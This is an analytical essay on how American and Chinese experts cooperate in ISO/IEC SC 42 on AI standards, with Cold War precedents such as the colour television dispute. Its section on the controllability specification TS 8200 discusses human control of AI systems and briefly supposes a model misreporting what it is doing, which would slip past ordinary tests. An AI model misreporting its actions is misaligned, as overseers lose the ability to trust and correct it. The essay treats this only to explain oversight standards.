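In NTSC, the American system, a wave carries the colour. The wave's phase, or position in its cycle, sets the hue, and its strength sets how vivid the colour is. If the phase shifts on the way to the viewer, the hues on the screen change. PAL, from West Germany, reverses part of the colour signal on every second line, so a phase shift of angle δ pushes the hue in opposite directions on successive lines. When the receiver averages the two lines, the hue errors cancel and the colour fades slightly, to cos δ of its proper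 strength, or about 94 percent for a 20-degree shift. SECAM, from France, sends two colour signals on alternate lines, and the receiver stores each line until the next one arrives. Phase errors hardly affect SECAM, but studios found its signal harder to mix.

A lot of money depended on the choice of a colour television standard. Time's *Europe*, a report from early 1965, gives estimates of up to six million sets and $4.2 billion in sales by 1970, with licence fees and royalties for the winner. Electronics (1964) had already reported that the CCIR's fourth meeting on the subject came no closer to agreement than the first three, and that the BBC wanted Britain to adopt NTSC at once.

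In January 1965 the French government sent its information minister, Alain Peyrefitte, to Moscow with technicians to demonstrate SECAM. Time suggested that recent French trade concessions might also influence the Soviet choice. RCA, the American electronics company, sent a mobile colour studio around Europe, with a stop in the Soviet Union. On 22 March, two days before the CCIR's next meeting opened in Vienna, France and the Soviet Union agreed to adopt SECAM together.

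Leslie Hayes, the CCIR's acting head, told the delegates in Vienna that its recommendations "must necessarily be based on technical reflections", according to *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)*. Members had often questioned the committee's technical role since the debates over black-and-white television in 1948. Many delegates were also not free to decide on technical grounds. During the meeting, the British minister responsible, Tony Benn, told Parliament that he was still instructing the delegation to advocate NTSC (Hansard, 1965).

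The last attempt came at the CCIR's full assembly in Oslo in summer 1966. A single worldwide system was on the agenda, according to an interview in Radio-Electronics (1967), and Soviet engineers had developed a further variant, called NIR. Shortly before the assembly, Hood (1966) called agreement "a fragile hope" in *The Colour War* and noted that more than technical merit was involved. Diplomacy made agreement harder, as President Charles de Gaulle had pulled France out of NATO's military command that spring and was on a state visit to the Soviet Union when the assembly opened. The delegates did not agree on a system. In 1967 Britain and West Germany began broadcasting in PAL, and France and the Soviet Union in SECAM. East Germany chose SECAM in 1969. A common explanation is that its leaders wanted to make West German television less attractive to their citizens.

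The talks had been failing before France and the Soviet Union made their deal, so Cold War politics was not the only cause. The split also did not follow the Iron Curtain, since France sided with the Soviet Union against its own Western allies. This cooperation between East and West made a wider agreement less likely because it committed two large markets before the engineers met.

Engineers could not agree on one design for either shipping containers or television. When a committee leaves such a dispute to the market, a common standard emerges only if the buyers want one. Shipping companies worked across borders and had every reason to settle on a single set of sizes. Television broadcasters served national audiences, often as public bodies, so a government could choose its own system and accept the result.

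### Comecon's standards and the Western embargo

The Soviet Union and its allies also had their own standards system under Comecon, the economic bloc they formed in 1949. A 1974 convention made Comecon standards binding on the members that accepted them. The system was not fully separate, because a bloc standard could copy an international one. In measurement, *Establishment of a single COMECON system of standards is a new stage* (Losev, Selivanov et al., 1979) presented Comecon's system as a further development of the Metre Convention in the socialist countries. Soviet bloc countries could therefore keep a regional system and still belong to the worldwide ones.

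Western governments meanwhile restricted exports to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work on 1 January 1950. The United States and its allies kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, including advanced computers. The controls also covered unpublished technical knowledge.

CoCom restricted access to much of what an engineer would need to use a standard in an advanced field. It did not decide who could sit on an ISO committee, and anyone could buy a published standard. But a Soviet specialist who read a Western text on computer equipment could not buy the equipment or ask its makers how they built it. The evidence that these restrictions explain the lack of Soviet posts in JTC 1 is weak. Italy and Belgium held no posts there either, and the Soviet computer industry was well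 behind its Western rivals.

Countries could dispute the embargo and still do technical work together in the same organisation. *A Pan-European Economic Space with the European Community at Its Core* (Romano, 2026) describes how the UN Economic Commission for Europe gave economic questions to groups of experts to keep politics out of them. Until Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet Union came only to the annual plenary sessions, where it attacked the embargo, while Polish and Czechoslovak delegates worked constructively in the technical committees. All the socialist states participated fully after 1954.

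The discussions became political again when the dispute was about who had the right to speak. The European Community wanted its Commission to represent its members on trade, but the socialist states did not recognise the Community. At a meeting in October 1971, they refused to accept the Commission's representative as a spokesman. When he spoke anyway, they behaved as if nobody had answered their questions. This irritated the delegates of the Community's six member states so much that a walkout seemed possible. Romano also shows that a 1970 report on harmonising norms and standards and removing other trade barriers led to years of argument in the trade committee, where each side blamed the other's practices.

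### China after 1979

The People's Republic of China joined ISO late, in 1978, after inviting the head of the Australian standards body and then ISO's secretary-general, Olle Sturen, to visit. Eleven years later it still held only three ISO posts, by Cooke's count.

China and the United States began technical cooperation soon after they opened diplomatic relations. They signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979 and added a protocol on metrology and standards in May, which brought in the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called. The protocol is a limited precedent for a US–China channel on AI because Washington and Beijing were drawing together against Moscow at the time. It shows that technical cooperation can follow a political opening, but not that cooperation survives hostility. The wider agreement did last into a period of rivalry, but when the two governments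 renewed it in December 2024, they confined it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies.

### Did the contact ease the rivalry?

In 1969, three years after the failure in Oslo, Sturen told ISO's council that "technical nationalism has disappeared". He was too optimistic, but the Cold War record supports the claim that contact can continue through bad relations. The Soviet Union stayed in ISO through the Vietnam War, the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the renewed hostility of the 1980s.

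There is much less evidence that the contact improved relations. The two countries' standards agencies developed closer ties when the rivalry was already ending. In about 1990, the chairman of the Soviet standards committee came to the United States to establish "close relations" and introduced his agency's first permanent representative there, according to NIST. A new Soviet consumer law was about to require tests on American products, which gave both sides a practical reason to talk. A US–Russian working group on standards first met in September 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and a memorandum on standards, testing and metrology followed at its second meeting, according to NIST. The timing suggests that better political relations made closer technical work possible.

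Later events fit the same pattern. Russia inherited the Soviet seat in ISO, and the Russian Standardization Institute describes the country as still closely involved there. That long membership did not stop relations between Russia and the West from collapsing after the invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. A defender of the channel could argue that relations would have been worse without it, which is hard to test. It would be unreasonable to expect a technical committee to prevent a war, so the fairer criticism is that agreement in one technical field rarely led to agreement in a more sensitive one.

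Weapons stayed outside the shared standards work, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact each standardised their own equipment. Scientists from both sides did work together on measurements that mattered for arms control, most notably in a group of seismologists that met in Geneva from 1976 to develop ways of detecting nuclear tests. Disarmament negotiators set up that group for the purpose, and it was not a spillover from the work on units or containers.

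### Why AI is a different case

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little with each other, so their companies seldom competed for the same customers. American and Chinese technology companies have much more to gain from common standards, but also much more to fight over. In this respect, AI standards may resemble those for colour television more than the metre. China is also a leading power in AI, whereas the Soviet Union was not one in computing, and Chinese experts hold posts in SC 42. A joint text on AI would therefore mean more than Soviet consent to a text on computers would have, but each government also has more reason to worry about what the other learns.

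Dual use is a second difficulty. Containers had military uses too, but the same AI model that writes software for a bank can look for weaknesses in another country's networks, which is why RAND is wary of sharing tests of hacking ability with China. Cold War committees mostly avoided this problem because of their subject matter. DeVaux notes that international standards in the 1950s and 1960s dealt almost entirely with basics such as vocabularies, units and interchangeable parts. The terms and concepts in SC 42's published standards have a good deal in common with those subjects, much more than a test for dangerous capabilities does.

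AI also changes faster than these bodies usually worked. In 1978 Sturen reported the "shocking fact" that an ISO standard took seven years on average, five in committee and two for approval and publication. By the late 1990s ISO aimed to finish certain new standards within three and a half years. A container built to the 1967 documents could stay in use for many years, so a slow committee did limited harm. A seven-year AI standards project that began in 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, would have finished in 2026. Its definitions might still have been usable, but tests designed for 2019 models would have been out of date.

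## How American and Chinese experts produce a text together in SC 42

SC 42 has 36 months to bring a project to its last vote. Under rules in force since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC automatically cancel projects that miss this deadline, although a standard can get one extension of up to a year. In 1978, ISO standards took seven years on average. The rules are in the current Directives from ISO/IEC (2026), the first edition to set a single procedure for both organisations. The Directives also determine how much influence an American or Chinese delegation has over a text, and when.

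Experts draft the text and argue over it in working groups. National bodies such as ANSI and SAC nominate the experts, comment on drafts and vote. Most votes in SC 42 belong to its "P-members", the national bodies that have committed to participate actively. In 2025, SC 42 had 49 P-members, and another 26 national bodies followed the work as observers, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

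### From a topic to a published standard

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A working group explores a topic | 24 months |
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start a project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | Until the group reaches consensus |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks per round |
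| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on an enquiry draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on a final draft, if the enquiry led to technical changes | 6 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | 6 weeks |

SC 42 can register a preliminary item without committing anyone to a standard. In April 2024 it registered one on the reliability of AI systems, led by C. Anantaram of India. The convenor of the trustworthiness working group counted five video calls to prepare a proposal (Filip, 2024, *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*), and in October the committee asked for a ballot on it.

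A proposal needs a justification, a nominated project leader and at least an outline of the text. Proposers who supply a full first draft, as the rules encourage, gain some of the first-mover advantage that Krasner described. The project goes ahead if two thirds of the P-members voting approve it and at least five of those in favour nominate an expert. A vote against counts only if the national body gives a written reason, though the secretariat may not judge its merits. Neither the United States nor China can therefore block the other's project alone. SC 42 could write a standard without experts from either country.

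Most of the joint drafting happens at the preparatory stage. The project leader manages the work and calls the meetings, and the committee may also appoint a project editor to maintain the text. Both must set aside their national positions, and the editor has to follow the group's instructions. Filip's working group held 41 video calls between the April and October 2024 plenaries, and its experts draft on a shared online platform. Filip doesn't list who joined the calls, so they show regular international contact but not how often Americans and Chinese spoke to each other.

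National bodies have their best chance to change the content at the committee stage, when the committee must respond to every comment. If any two P-members disagree with the secretariat's plan to move a draft forward, the committee has to discuss it at a meeting. The committee circulates successive drafts until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. A delegation that keeps objecting on the record has a right to be heard and can appeal, but it has no veto. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they may proceed if they can't. When consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter.

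SC 42's chair and committee manager both come from the American national body, so the power to judge consensus gives the United States a procedural role that China lacks. This power is hard to abuse, because if the chair declared consensus despite objections from many members, the draft would probably fail the enquiry ballot that follows.

### Counting an enquiry ballot

An enquiry draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those from other national bodies, are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes submitted without technical comments.

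Suppose 28 P-members vote for a standard on testing AI systems, 12 vote against it, the other nine abstain, and nobody else votes. Support among P-members is 28 ÷ 40, or 70 percent, which is enough for the first test. But the votes against are 12 ÷ 40, or 30 percent, which is more than a quarter, so the draft fails.

Now suppose that ten national bodies that are not P-members also vote in favour. The share of P-members in favour stays at 70 percent, while the share of all votes against falls to 12 ÷ 50, or 24 percent, and the draft passes. It would also pass without those ten votes if three of the twelve opponents had sent no technical comments, because their votes would not count. That would leave 9 against out of 37, again about 24 percent.

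When 40 valid votes are cast, eleven votes against are enough to stop a draft. The United States or China would need ten other countries to vote with it, and all eleven would have to give technical reasons. That requirement prevents openly political votes but probably not disguised ones, since a competent engineer can find a technical fault in almost any draft. If a country's comments are not clearly technical, the committee's officers have to discuss them with its national body, and any dispute goes to the management board above the committee.

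Ballots in SC 42 have had many abstentions. Filip reports an internal ballot on whether to propose a standard for managing the risks of generative AI, with 23 in favour, 6 against and 11 abstaining. Filip gives the support as 79.3 percent, which is 23 ÷ 29 and excludes abstentions. Including them would have lowered it to 57.5 percent. A specification on reducing bias passed its second ballot by 28 votes to 1, also with 11 abstentions. A country with doubts can therefore abstain without making it harder for the others to agree.

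### Standards, specifications and reports

SC 42 publishes three main kinds of document. An international standard normally goes through all the stages from proposal to publication. Like a standard, a technical specification can contain requirements, but committees use it when a subject is still developing or when they have failed to agree on a standard. It can skip the committee and enquiry stages and needs the support of two thirds of the P-members voting. A technical report only gives information, such as a survey or a collection of use cases. It may not contain requirements or recommendations, and a simple majority can approve it.

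The specification is a useful format for two rivals because ISO and IEC allow competing specifications with different technical solutions, provided none conflicts with an existing standard. If American and Chinese experts could not agree on one way to test a system, SC 42 could publish both methods, much as the container committee once published three series of sizes. But this would not help a company that wanted a single test result valid in both countries.

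Until October 2026, committees chose a development track for each project, commonly 24 or 36 months. SC 42 often needed the longer one. At its two plenaries in 2024, it moved seven projects to 36 months, including an amendment to its basic vocabulary of AI terms. Some projects needed even more time. The committee extended the deadline for its specification on explainability by nine months, to November 2024, and published it in September 2025.

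In a letter to committees in May, ISO (2026) announced that a single, stricter deadline would replace the tracks. A project must now also reach the enquiry stage at least six months before its 36 months run out. This should keep texts from going out of date before they are published, but it also makes delay a more effective way to block a standard. A delegation may be able to stop one without winning a vote if it can prolong the argument enough. It is too early to tell whether any delegation will try this.

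However, slow progress is not a reliable sign of obstruction. Filip's group cancelled two meetings on the robustness of neural networks because nobody had contributed any material.

### A Chinese and an American co-editor

The clearest case of joint leadership dates from SC 42's plenary in Seoul in April 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records the committee's support for Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as co-editors of a proposed standard on measuring AI performance. No country objected or abstained. The project covers the routine tasks of sorting items into categories, predicting a number, grouping similar items and making recommendations. By 2025, the working group on computational approaches, which Ning Sun of China convenes, had performance measurement for AI tasks among its projects.

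By April 2024, Washington had been restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China for eighteen months, yet neither national body found it unacceptable to share the editing of a standard. The two editors may not have worked closely together, since co-editors can divide a text between them or leave most of it to one person. The committee gave no reason for choosing two editors. It may have wanted a balance between the countries, or it may simply have had two qualified volunteers.

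The new Directives provide for one project leader and, if the committee wants one, one project editor. A future Chinese–American pair would have to divide these jobs, and the leader would have more power because the leader runs the meetings and reports on progress.

Chinese experts have also edited texts without an American partner. Xiaoqi Cao edited SC 42's 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Takashi Egawa of Japan is the editor of the committee's planned guidance on human oversight, which extends that specification.

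### The American objections of October 2024

The next plenary, in Versailles, saw more disagreement. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) contains six requests to open a ballot on a new project, and the United States objected to four of them. One of those four had a proposed editor from China, and the other three had proposed editors from India. The table shows these six requests and the four from Seoul.

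| Meeting (2024) | Proposed project | Proposed editor from | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Performance measurement | China and United States | None | None |
| April | Lightweight AI systems | South Korea | United States | None |
| April | Terminology for healthcare AI | OECD | None | None |
| April | Measuring uncertainty in AI systems | Germany | None | None |
| October | Describing machine learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, South Korea, Luxembourg, Sweden |
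| October | Removing identities from training data | India | United States | Brazil |
| October | Assessing reliability | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| October | Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | Australia, Brazil |
| October | Human–machine teaming | Japan | None | Brazil |
| October | Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |

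These countries objected to launching a ballot, which is not the same as voting against the project. The committee adopted all ten requests.

Rivalry with China is a poor explanation for the whole pattern of votes, though it could explain the American objection to the Chinese-led proposal. The United States also objected to all three Indian-led proposals and to one of the two from South Korea, an American ally. Britain objected to four of the October requests. The Chinese-led proposal drew two objections, fewer than the four against the Indian-led proposal on generative AI. It had the most abstentions, seven, although Brazil abstained on every request that day.

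Decisions from the Seoul meeting also count against explaining the American objections by nationality alone. SC 42 had unanimously appointed Wanzhong Ma, the Chinese expert it later proposed as editor of the model description standard, as its liaison to JTC 1's committee on user interfaces. It had also unanimously registered preliminary items on reliability and on removing identities from training data, under the same two Indian experts. The American delegation accepted Ma as liaison and both topics as preliminary items, and objected only when the committee was about to ask members to commit to a full project.

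Workload may partly explain the objections. In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed the growth of its programme and "call fatigue" among its challenges, and it had set up a group on best practices for new proposals. A national body that thinks the committee has too many projects will object to new ones whoever leads them. Workload explains Britain's record fairly well, since Britain also objected to giving two existing projects more time, but it explains the American record less well, because the United States let the Japanese and South Korean proposals through on the same day.

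The American delegates may also have objected to the South Korean proposal on lightweight AI systems, meaning systems that run on limited resources, because they wanted a clearer boundary between it and the same working group's separate project on training efficiency. The United States objected in April but not in October, when the committee changed the proposed project's scope to exclude training efficiency.

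At least three of the five proposals that the United States had opposed appear to have gone ahead. By September 2025, SC 42 listed model description and the quality of generative AI output among its new areas, and lightweight AI systems among its existing projects. American experts may have won changes to the proposals first, or other countries may have outvoted the United States.

China did not object to or abstain on any resolution at either plenary. This is weak evidence that it agreed with them all, because only six countries objected to anything, and India was not among them either. The resolutions don't show whether Chinese delegates supported every proposal, raised their concerns earlier in the working groups, or decided not to oppose other countries' projects in the hope of support for their own.

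Two plenaries are also a small sample, since SC 42 had held 17 by April 2026. The resolutions give national positions without reasons, so readers cannot tell whether a company, a ministry or a single expert was behind an objection. The written justifications that national bodies attach to their votes against a proposal, and their comments on drafts, would be better evidence. ISO restricts SC 42's working documents to people with a user account, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim that the work stays technical.

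### Who holds the posts

SC 42's 2025 plan lists 19 officer posts in the committee and its working groups, including groups it shares with other committees. The United States and Ireland held four each, Japan three and China one.

The balance among project editors is different. In October 2024 SC 42 reappointed editors to 27 positions. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, and China and the United States had two each. The list does not cover every project, but it suggests that editors from third countries do much of the drafting on which China and the United States have to agree. This probably helps the channel, because an American delegation can accept a change more easily from a German editor than from a Chinese one, even if the wording is the same.

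The country listed for a post can also mislead. When JTC 1 named Wael Diab as SC 42's chair, he was a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, so his post would count as American by country but Chinese by employer. Neither classification shows how he ran the committee, but his case is a reason not to assume that delegates act for the country listed next to their names.

Under the new Directives, ISO encourages secretariats to consider candidates for chair from other countries, so ANSI could nominate someone who is not American when Diab's term ends, though it does not have to.

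A country can influence the agenda without holding a post. Filip's group looked for gaps in its programme by comparing it with the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and a Singaporean framework. Filip mentions no Chinese rules in this comparison. A topic that matters to American regulators could therefore reach the group through a NIST document, while Chinese experts would have to propose their topics directly.

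### Chengdu, November 2025

SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, held its plenary in Chengdu from 10 to 14 November 2025. The attendance list includes 27 P-members, among them China, the United States, Russia and Iran (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). Lisa Rajchel of ANSI served as committee manager, so the American national body ran the secretariat of a meeting in China at the end of a year of tariff disputes.

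SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China, puts the total at more than 100 delegates. The Chinese delegation had 29 members from industry, universities and research institutes. Fan Kefeng, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, led the delegation. The institute runs China's mirror committee for SC 42.

The most visible disagreement at Chengdu concerned SC 43, the JTC 1 subcommittee for brain–computer interfaces, whose chair, Yu Yuntao, is Chinese. Delegates from Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned its scope. Yu answered them, a group within SC 43 took on clarifying the scope, and JTC 1 asked for a progress report at its next plenary. American and British delegates were challenging Chinese-led work, as they had in Versailles, but they did so by asking what the subcommittee should cover. JTC 1 treated the dispute as a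 question of boundaries between committees, regardless of what the delegates' governments thought about Chinese leadership in the field.

The same meeting set up a group on neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain), with the Chinese expert Pan Gang as convenor. SESEC's report, which relies on a Chinese account, presents this and other new posts and projects as accomplishments of the Chinese delegation. People who count posts and projects as national accomplishments do not see the committee as a purely technical forum, but the posts are worth having only while other countries keep attending.

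The American and Chinese delegations kept attending. At its Chengdu meeting, JTC 1 scheduled its next plenary for 4 to 8 May 2026 in São Paulo, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) again lists China, the United States and Russia among those present. The American and Chinese presidents agreed to open talks on AI that same month, but JTC 1 had set the plenary date six months earlier.

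## What the two sides have agreed on terms, risk management and testing

SC 42's texts on terms, risk management and testing mostly give organisations guidance on describing and managing their AI systems. Few set a result that a system has to achieve. All are voluntary. SC 42 adopts them by ballot, so a text can pass even if the United States or China votes against it.

| Text | Subject | What it contains | Latest known stage |
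|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terms and concepts | Definitions | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | Guidance | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems | Requirements that auditors can check | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Requirements and guidance | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Guidance | Enquiry ballot opened in November 2025 |
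| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Guidance | Final draft in 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Generative AI risks | Guidance | Committee draft in May 2026 |

### A common definition of an AI system

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans define. The definition doesn't specify a technique, so it covers both chatbots and chess programs built from hand-written rules, and experts who disagree about what intelligence is can still accept it.

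A definition that broad is less useful to a regulator. The EU's AI Act adds that an AI system must infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs, which is meant to exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. When a law relies on a definition, its wording determines which products carry legal duties. Companies and governments therefore have reasons unrelated to engineering to care about the wording, which is one reason a shared definition is hard to reach.

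Another reason is that familiar words mean different things in different trades. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), compares how SC 42's own texts use "control". In risk management it means an organisation's ability to restrict activities that create risk. In functional safety it can mean either reducing a risk or steering equipment. An auditor and an engineer could agree that a system needs more control but mean different things. Translation adds to the problem, since "secure and controllable" in Chinese technology policy often means technology that foreigners cannot cut off or tamper with, while TS 8200 uses "controllable" only in an engineering sense.

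SC 42 was still working on such problems two years after it published its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. In October 2024 Filip listed explainability, transparency and automation among the concepts that its working groups needed to coordinate. The committee then planned an expert review of the vocabulary, to take place 18 months before the formal review due in 2027.

The vocabulary also came out a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wei Wei of Germany is editing an amendment that adds terms for generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content. The amendment's enquiry ballot closed in November 2025, and its project record (2025) gives March 2027 as the publication date, more than four years after ChatGPT's release.

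### Risk management without a fixed limit

ISO/IEC 23894, which Peter Deussen of Germany edited, applies ISO's general risk management method to AI. For example, a hospital that wants software to decide which patients a doctor should see first would list what could go wrong, such as the software missing heart attacks in younger women. It would estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, decide which risks it can accept, take measures against the rest, and keep checking after the software is in use. The standard supplies typical objectives and sources of risk to start from, but the hospital decides how many missed heart attacks it can accept.

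ISO/IEC 42001 turns this kind of process into requirements. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks to itself and effects on other people, and choose safeguards. It must compare them with a list in an annex and justify anything it leaves out. It must audit itself and correct any problems it finds. Outside auditors can then certify the management system.

The auditor examines the organisation's procedures and records but does not test its models. Two companies with the same certificate may accept very different levels of risk. For a Chinese buyer, an American supplier's certificate is evidence that somebody is responsible for AI risk and that the company reviews its decisions, but it is weak evidence of how a particular model behaves.

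The standard can also lack detail on staff competence. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), a French-language paper, notes that the relevant provisions deal with the performance of AI. It recommends that a European version set more precise requirements and also cover the competence needed for human oversight.

### Testing

SC 42 created the 42119 series on testing AI in October 2024. Adam Leon Smith of the United Kingdom convenes the group responsible for the series, which SC 42 shares with the committee for software engineering. Part 2 gives an overview. Part 3 covers verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). It took over an existing project that Raghavendra Bhat of India co-edited.

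ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the final draft of Part 3, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system cannot produce certain outputs for a defined range of inputs. Simulation runs the system in an artificial environment, and evaluation measures how it performs. The draft describes approaches and gives guidance on processes, so a company in Seattle and another in Shenzhen could both follow it, choose different data and pass marks, and get results that nobody can compare. Comparable numbers are more likely to come from the performance measurement project that has a Chinese and an American co-editor, although it covers only routine tasks. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are separate from both.

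### What TS 8200 means by control

Xiaoqi Cao of China edited TS 8200, a specification that deals more directly with safety than most of SC 42's work. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller, meaning an authorised human or another external agent, intervene in its functioning. The controller acts through control points, the parts of the system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch or a software function.

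To be controllable, a system must be able to show the controller its state well enough for the controller to act. It must also accept the controller's instructions and carry them out, so that its state changes.

Suppose a company builds a robot that delivers medicines along hospital corridors. Without the specification, its engineers might add a red stop button and consider the matter closed. To follow TS 8200, they would first divide the robot's behaviour into states, such as waiting, moving, opening a door and stopped. The specification recommends that each state:

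- means something for the job the system does;
- lasts long enough for someone to test it;
- is visible to qualified people, for example in a log;
- can be entered through a defined set of operations.

The engineers would then decide which control points work in each state. A stop command that is harmless in an empty corridor might trap a patient if the robot is halfway through a door.

They would also have to plan how control passes from one controller to another. When a nurse takes over from the software that manages the fleet, both may briefly be steering, or neither. TS 8200 calls this uncertainty during control transfer and recommends careful design to remove or reduce it. For example, the robot could confirm the handover before the nurse starts to steer.

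The specification also covers the downsides of intervening, including the time, energy and materials that a control uses and side effects such as a stopped robot blocking a corridor. Finally, the company would test whether the controls work and record the results. Two annexes give examples of the documentation.

Under the specification's strict definition, a safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or a loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any uncertain state, so a developer who doesn't know whether a state is safe has to treat it as unsafe.

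One kind of unsafe state is the "out of control state", in which the system cannot listen for feasible instructions or carry them out. The hospital robot would be in this state if it lost its network connection and had no other control point, even if it was driving perfectly. The listed causes include broken communications, limited resources and "system defection". "Defection" is probably a slip for "defect", not a reference to an AI that turns against its operators.

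All this is easier to apply to a robot than to a large language model. The developer of an AI agent that writes and runs code could define states such as "waiting for approval", "running code" and "paused", but these describe the software around the model and reveal little about what the model will do next. TS 8200 allows such definitions because it lets developers represent a system's state through observable characteristics instead of internal parameters. It also recommends controllability as an aid when a technique cannot be fully explained. If a model misreported what it was doing, the system would fail the first condition for controllability, but ordinary functional tests might not detect the failure.

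The text shows little sign of national politics. Of its 31 definitions, 17 come from earlier standards, including American-influenced vocabularies that ISO and IEC share with IEEE. Four of those 17 come from a standard on knowledge engineering that Ruiqi Li of China edited. The other 14 definitions are new, including central ones such as "controller", "control point" and "safe state". A Chinese editor therefore oversaw the wording that later SC 42 texts on control will use. CSA, a Canadian standards organisation, has already adopted the specification.

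### Human oversight as controllability plus a person

TS 8200 does not specify whether the controller is a person, so one AI system could be the controller of another. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, closes this gap by extending TS 8200 to cover human control and monitoring of AI systems. Filip summed up the approach as "controllability + human". The draft's editor is Takashi Egawa of Japan.

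Controllability is not enough to ensure human oversight. Suppose a bank uses software to recommend which loans to grant, and an employee can overrule it with one click. The software meets both conditions in TS 8200 because it shows its state and obeys instructions. But if the employee has 30 seconds for each application and has learned that the software is usually right, nobody is really overseeing it.

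Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with this problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that people responsible for oversight should understand what a system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust its outputs too much), and be able to reject an output or stop the system safely. To check this, a developer has to test people as well as software. The bank could mix known errors into the recommendations and count how many its employees catch. The paper lists the draft of ISO/IEC 42105 among the texts meant to guide such tests.

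Filip's group followed regional regulation while drafting the guidance, so the Chinese-edited definitions in TS 8200 could enter European practice, though only indirectly, because CEN and CENELEC write the Act's harmonised standards.

The work has been slow. The group planned to reach the enquiry stage in February 2025, but the ballot did not open until 24 November. The group also split the subject in two. Egawa's text builds on the engineering concepts in TS 8200, and a separate preliminary project covers governance, including what oversight means for an organisation's management. Experts from many countries found it harder to settle who in a company has the authority to stop a system than to describe the stop mechanism. In October 2024 the group concluded that the governance project needed more work, and Nicholas Poirier of Canada took it over from Egawa.

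### China's guideline on generative AI risks

At a press conference on 24 November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) presented a guideline on the risks of generative AI. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), China developed it jointly with "multiple countries" in response to risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. SAMR called it the world's first international standards proposal on the governance of generative AI. The guideline's title, as given in Xinhua's Chinese-language report (2026), matches that of TS 25568, a technical specification from SC 42's trustworthiness group.

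TS 25568 may well be the first ISO/IEC project on managing the risks of generative AI as a whole, but the claim to be first holds only in that narrow sense. SCMP's *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* describes two standards on the security of generative AI that companies from both countries released in April 2024. The World Digital Technology Academy, a nonprofit, organised that work. Researchers from Nvidia and other companies wrote one standard, and employees of the Chinese company Ant wrote the other. SC 42 had also begun an amendment on generative AI terms by then.

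It was also still a proposal, by SAMR's own description. DIN, the German national body, dates the start of the project to 12 February 2025. The committee draft went out on 8 May 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record (2026), almost nine months later than planned. The original plan was to publish in January 2027.

The idea for guidance on generative AI risks came from China. SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a proposal form dated 8 April 2024, lists Qing An of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, as project leader. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's form for the official ballot that opened in October (2024) still listed An as leader, but it listed SC 42 itself as the proposer and Heather Benko of ANSI as the contact. ANSI, the American national body, therefore administered a ballot on a project that a Chinese engineer was to lead.

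It is not publicly known whether American experts are helping to write the draft. The United States can comment and vote on it as a member of SC 42, but Chinese officials did not name any partner country. Benko's name is on the form because she handles all of SC 42's ballots, so it is not evidence of American support. That same month the United States objected to a different project on generative AI, so it may not support this one.

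American ideas did reach the text of the Chinese-led proposal. Filip reports that the group behind it grew out of one that compared SC 42's programme with the risk management framework of NIST, a US government agency. ISO's outline of the guideline, from June 2024, also shares distinctive wording with the draft profile on generative AI that NIST had published in April. Both include the phrase "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" and warn of "emotional entanglement" between people and AI systems. The outline's bibliography lists only ISO and IEC documents, but the overlap is too close to be a coincidence.

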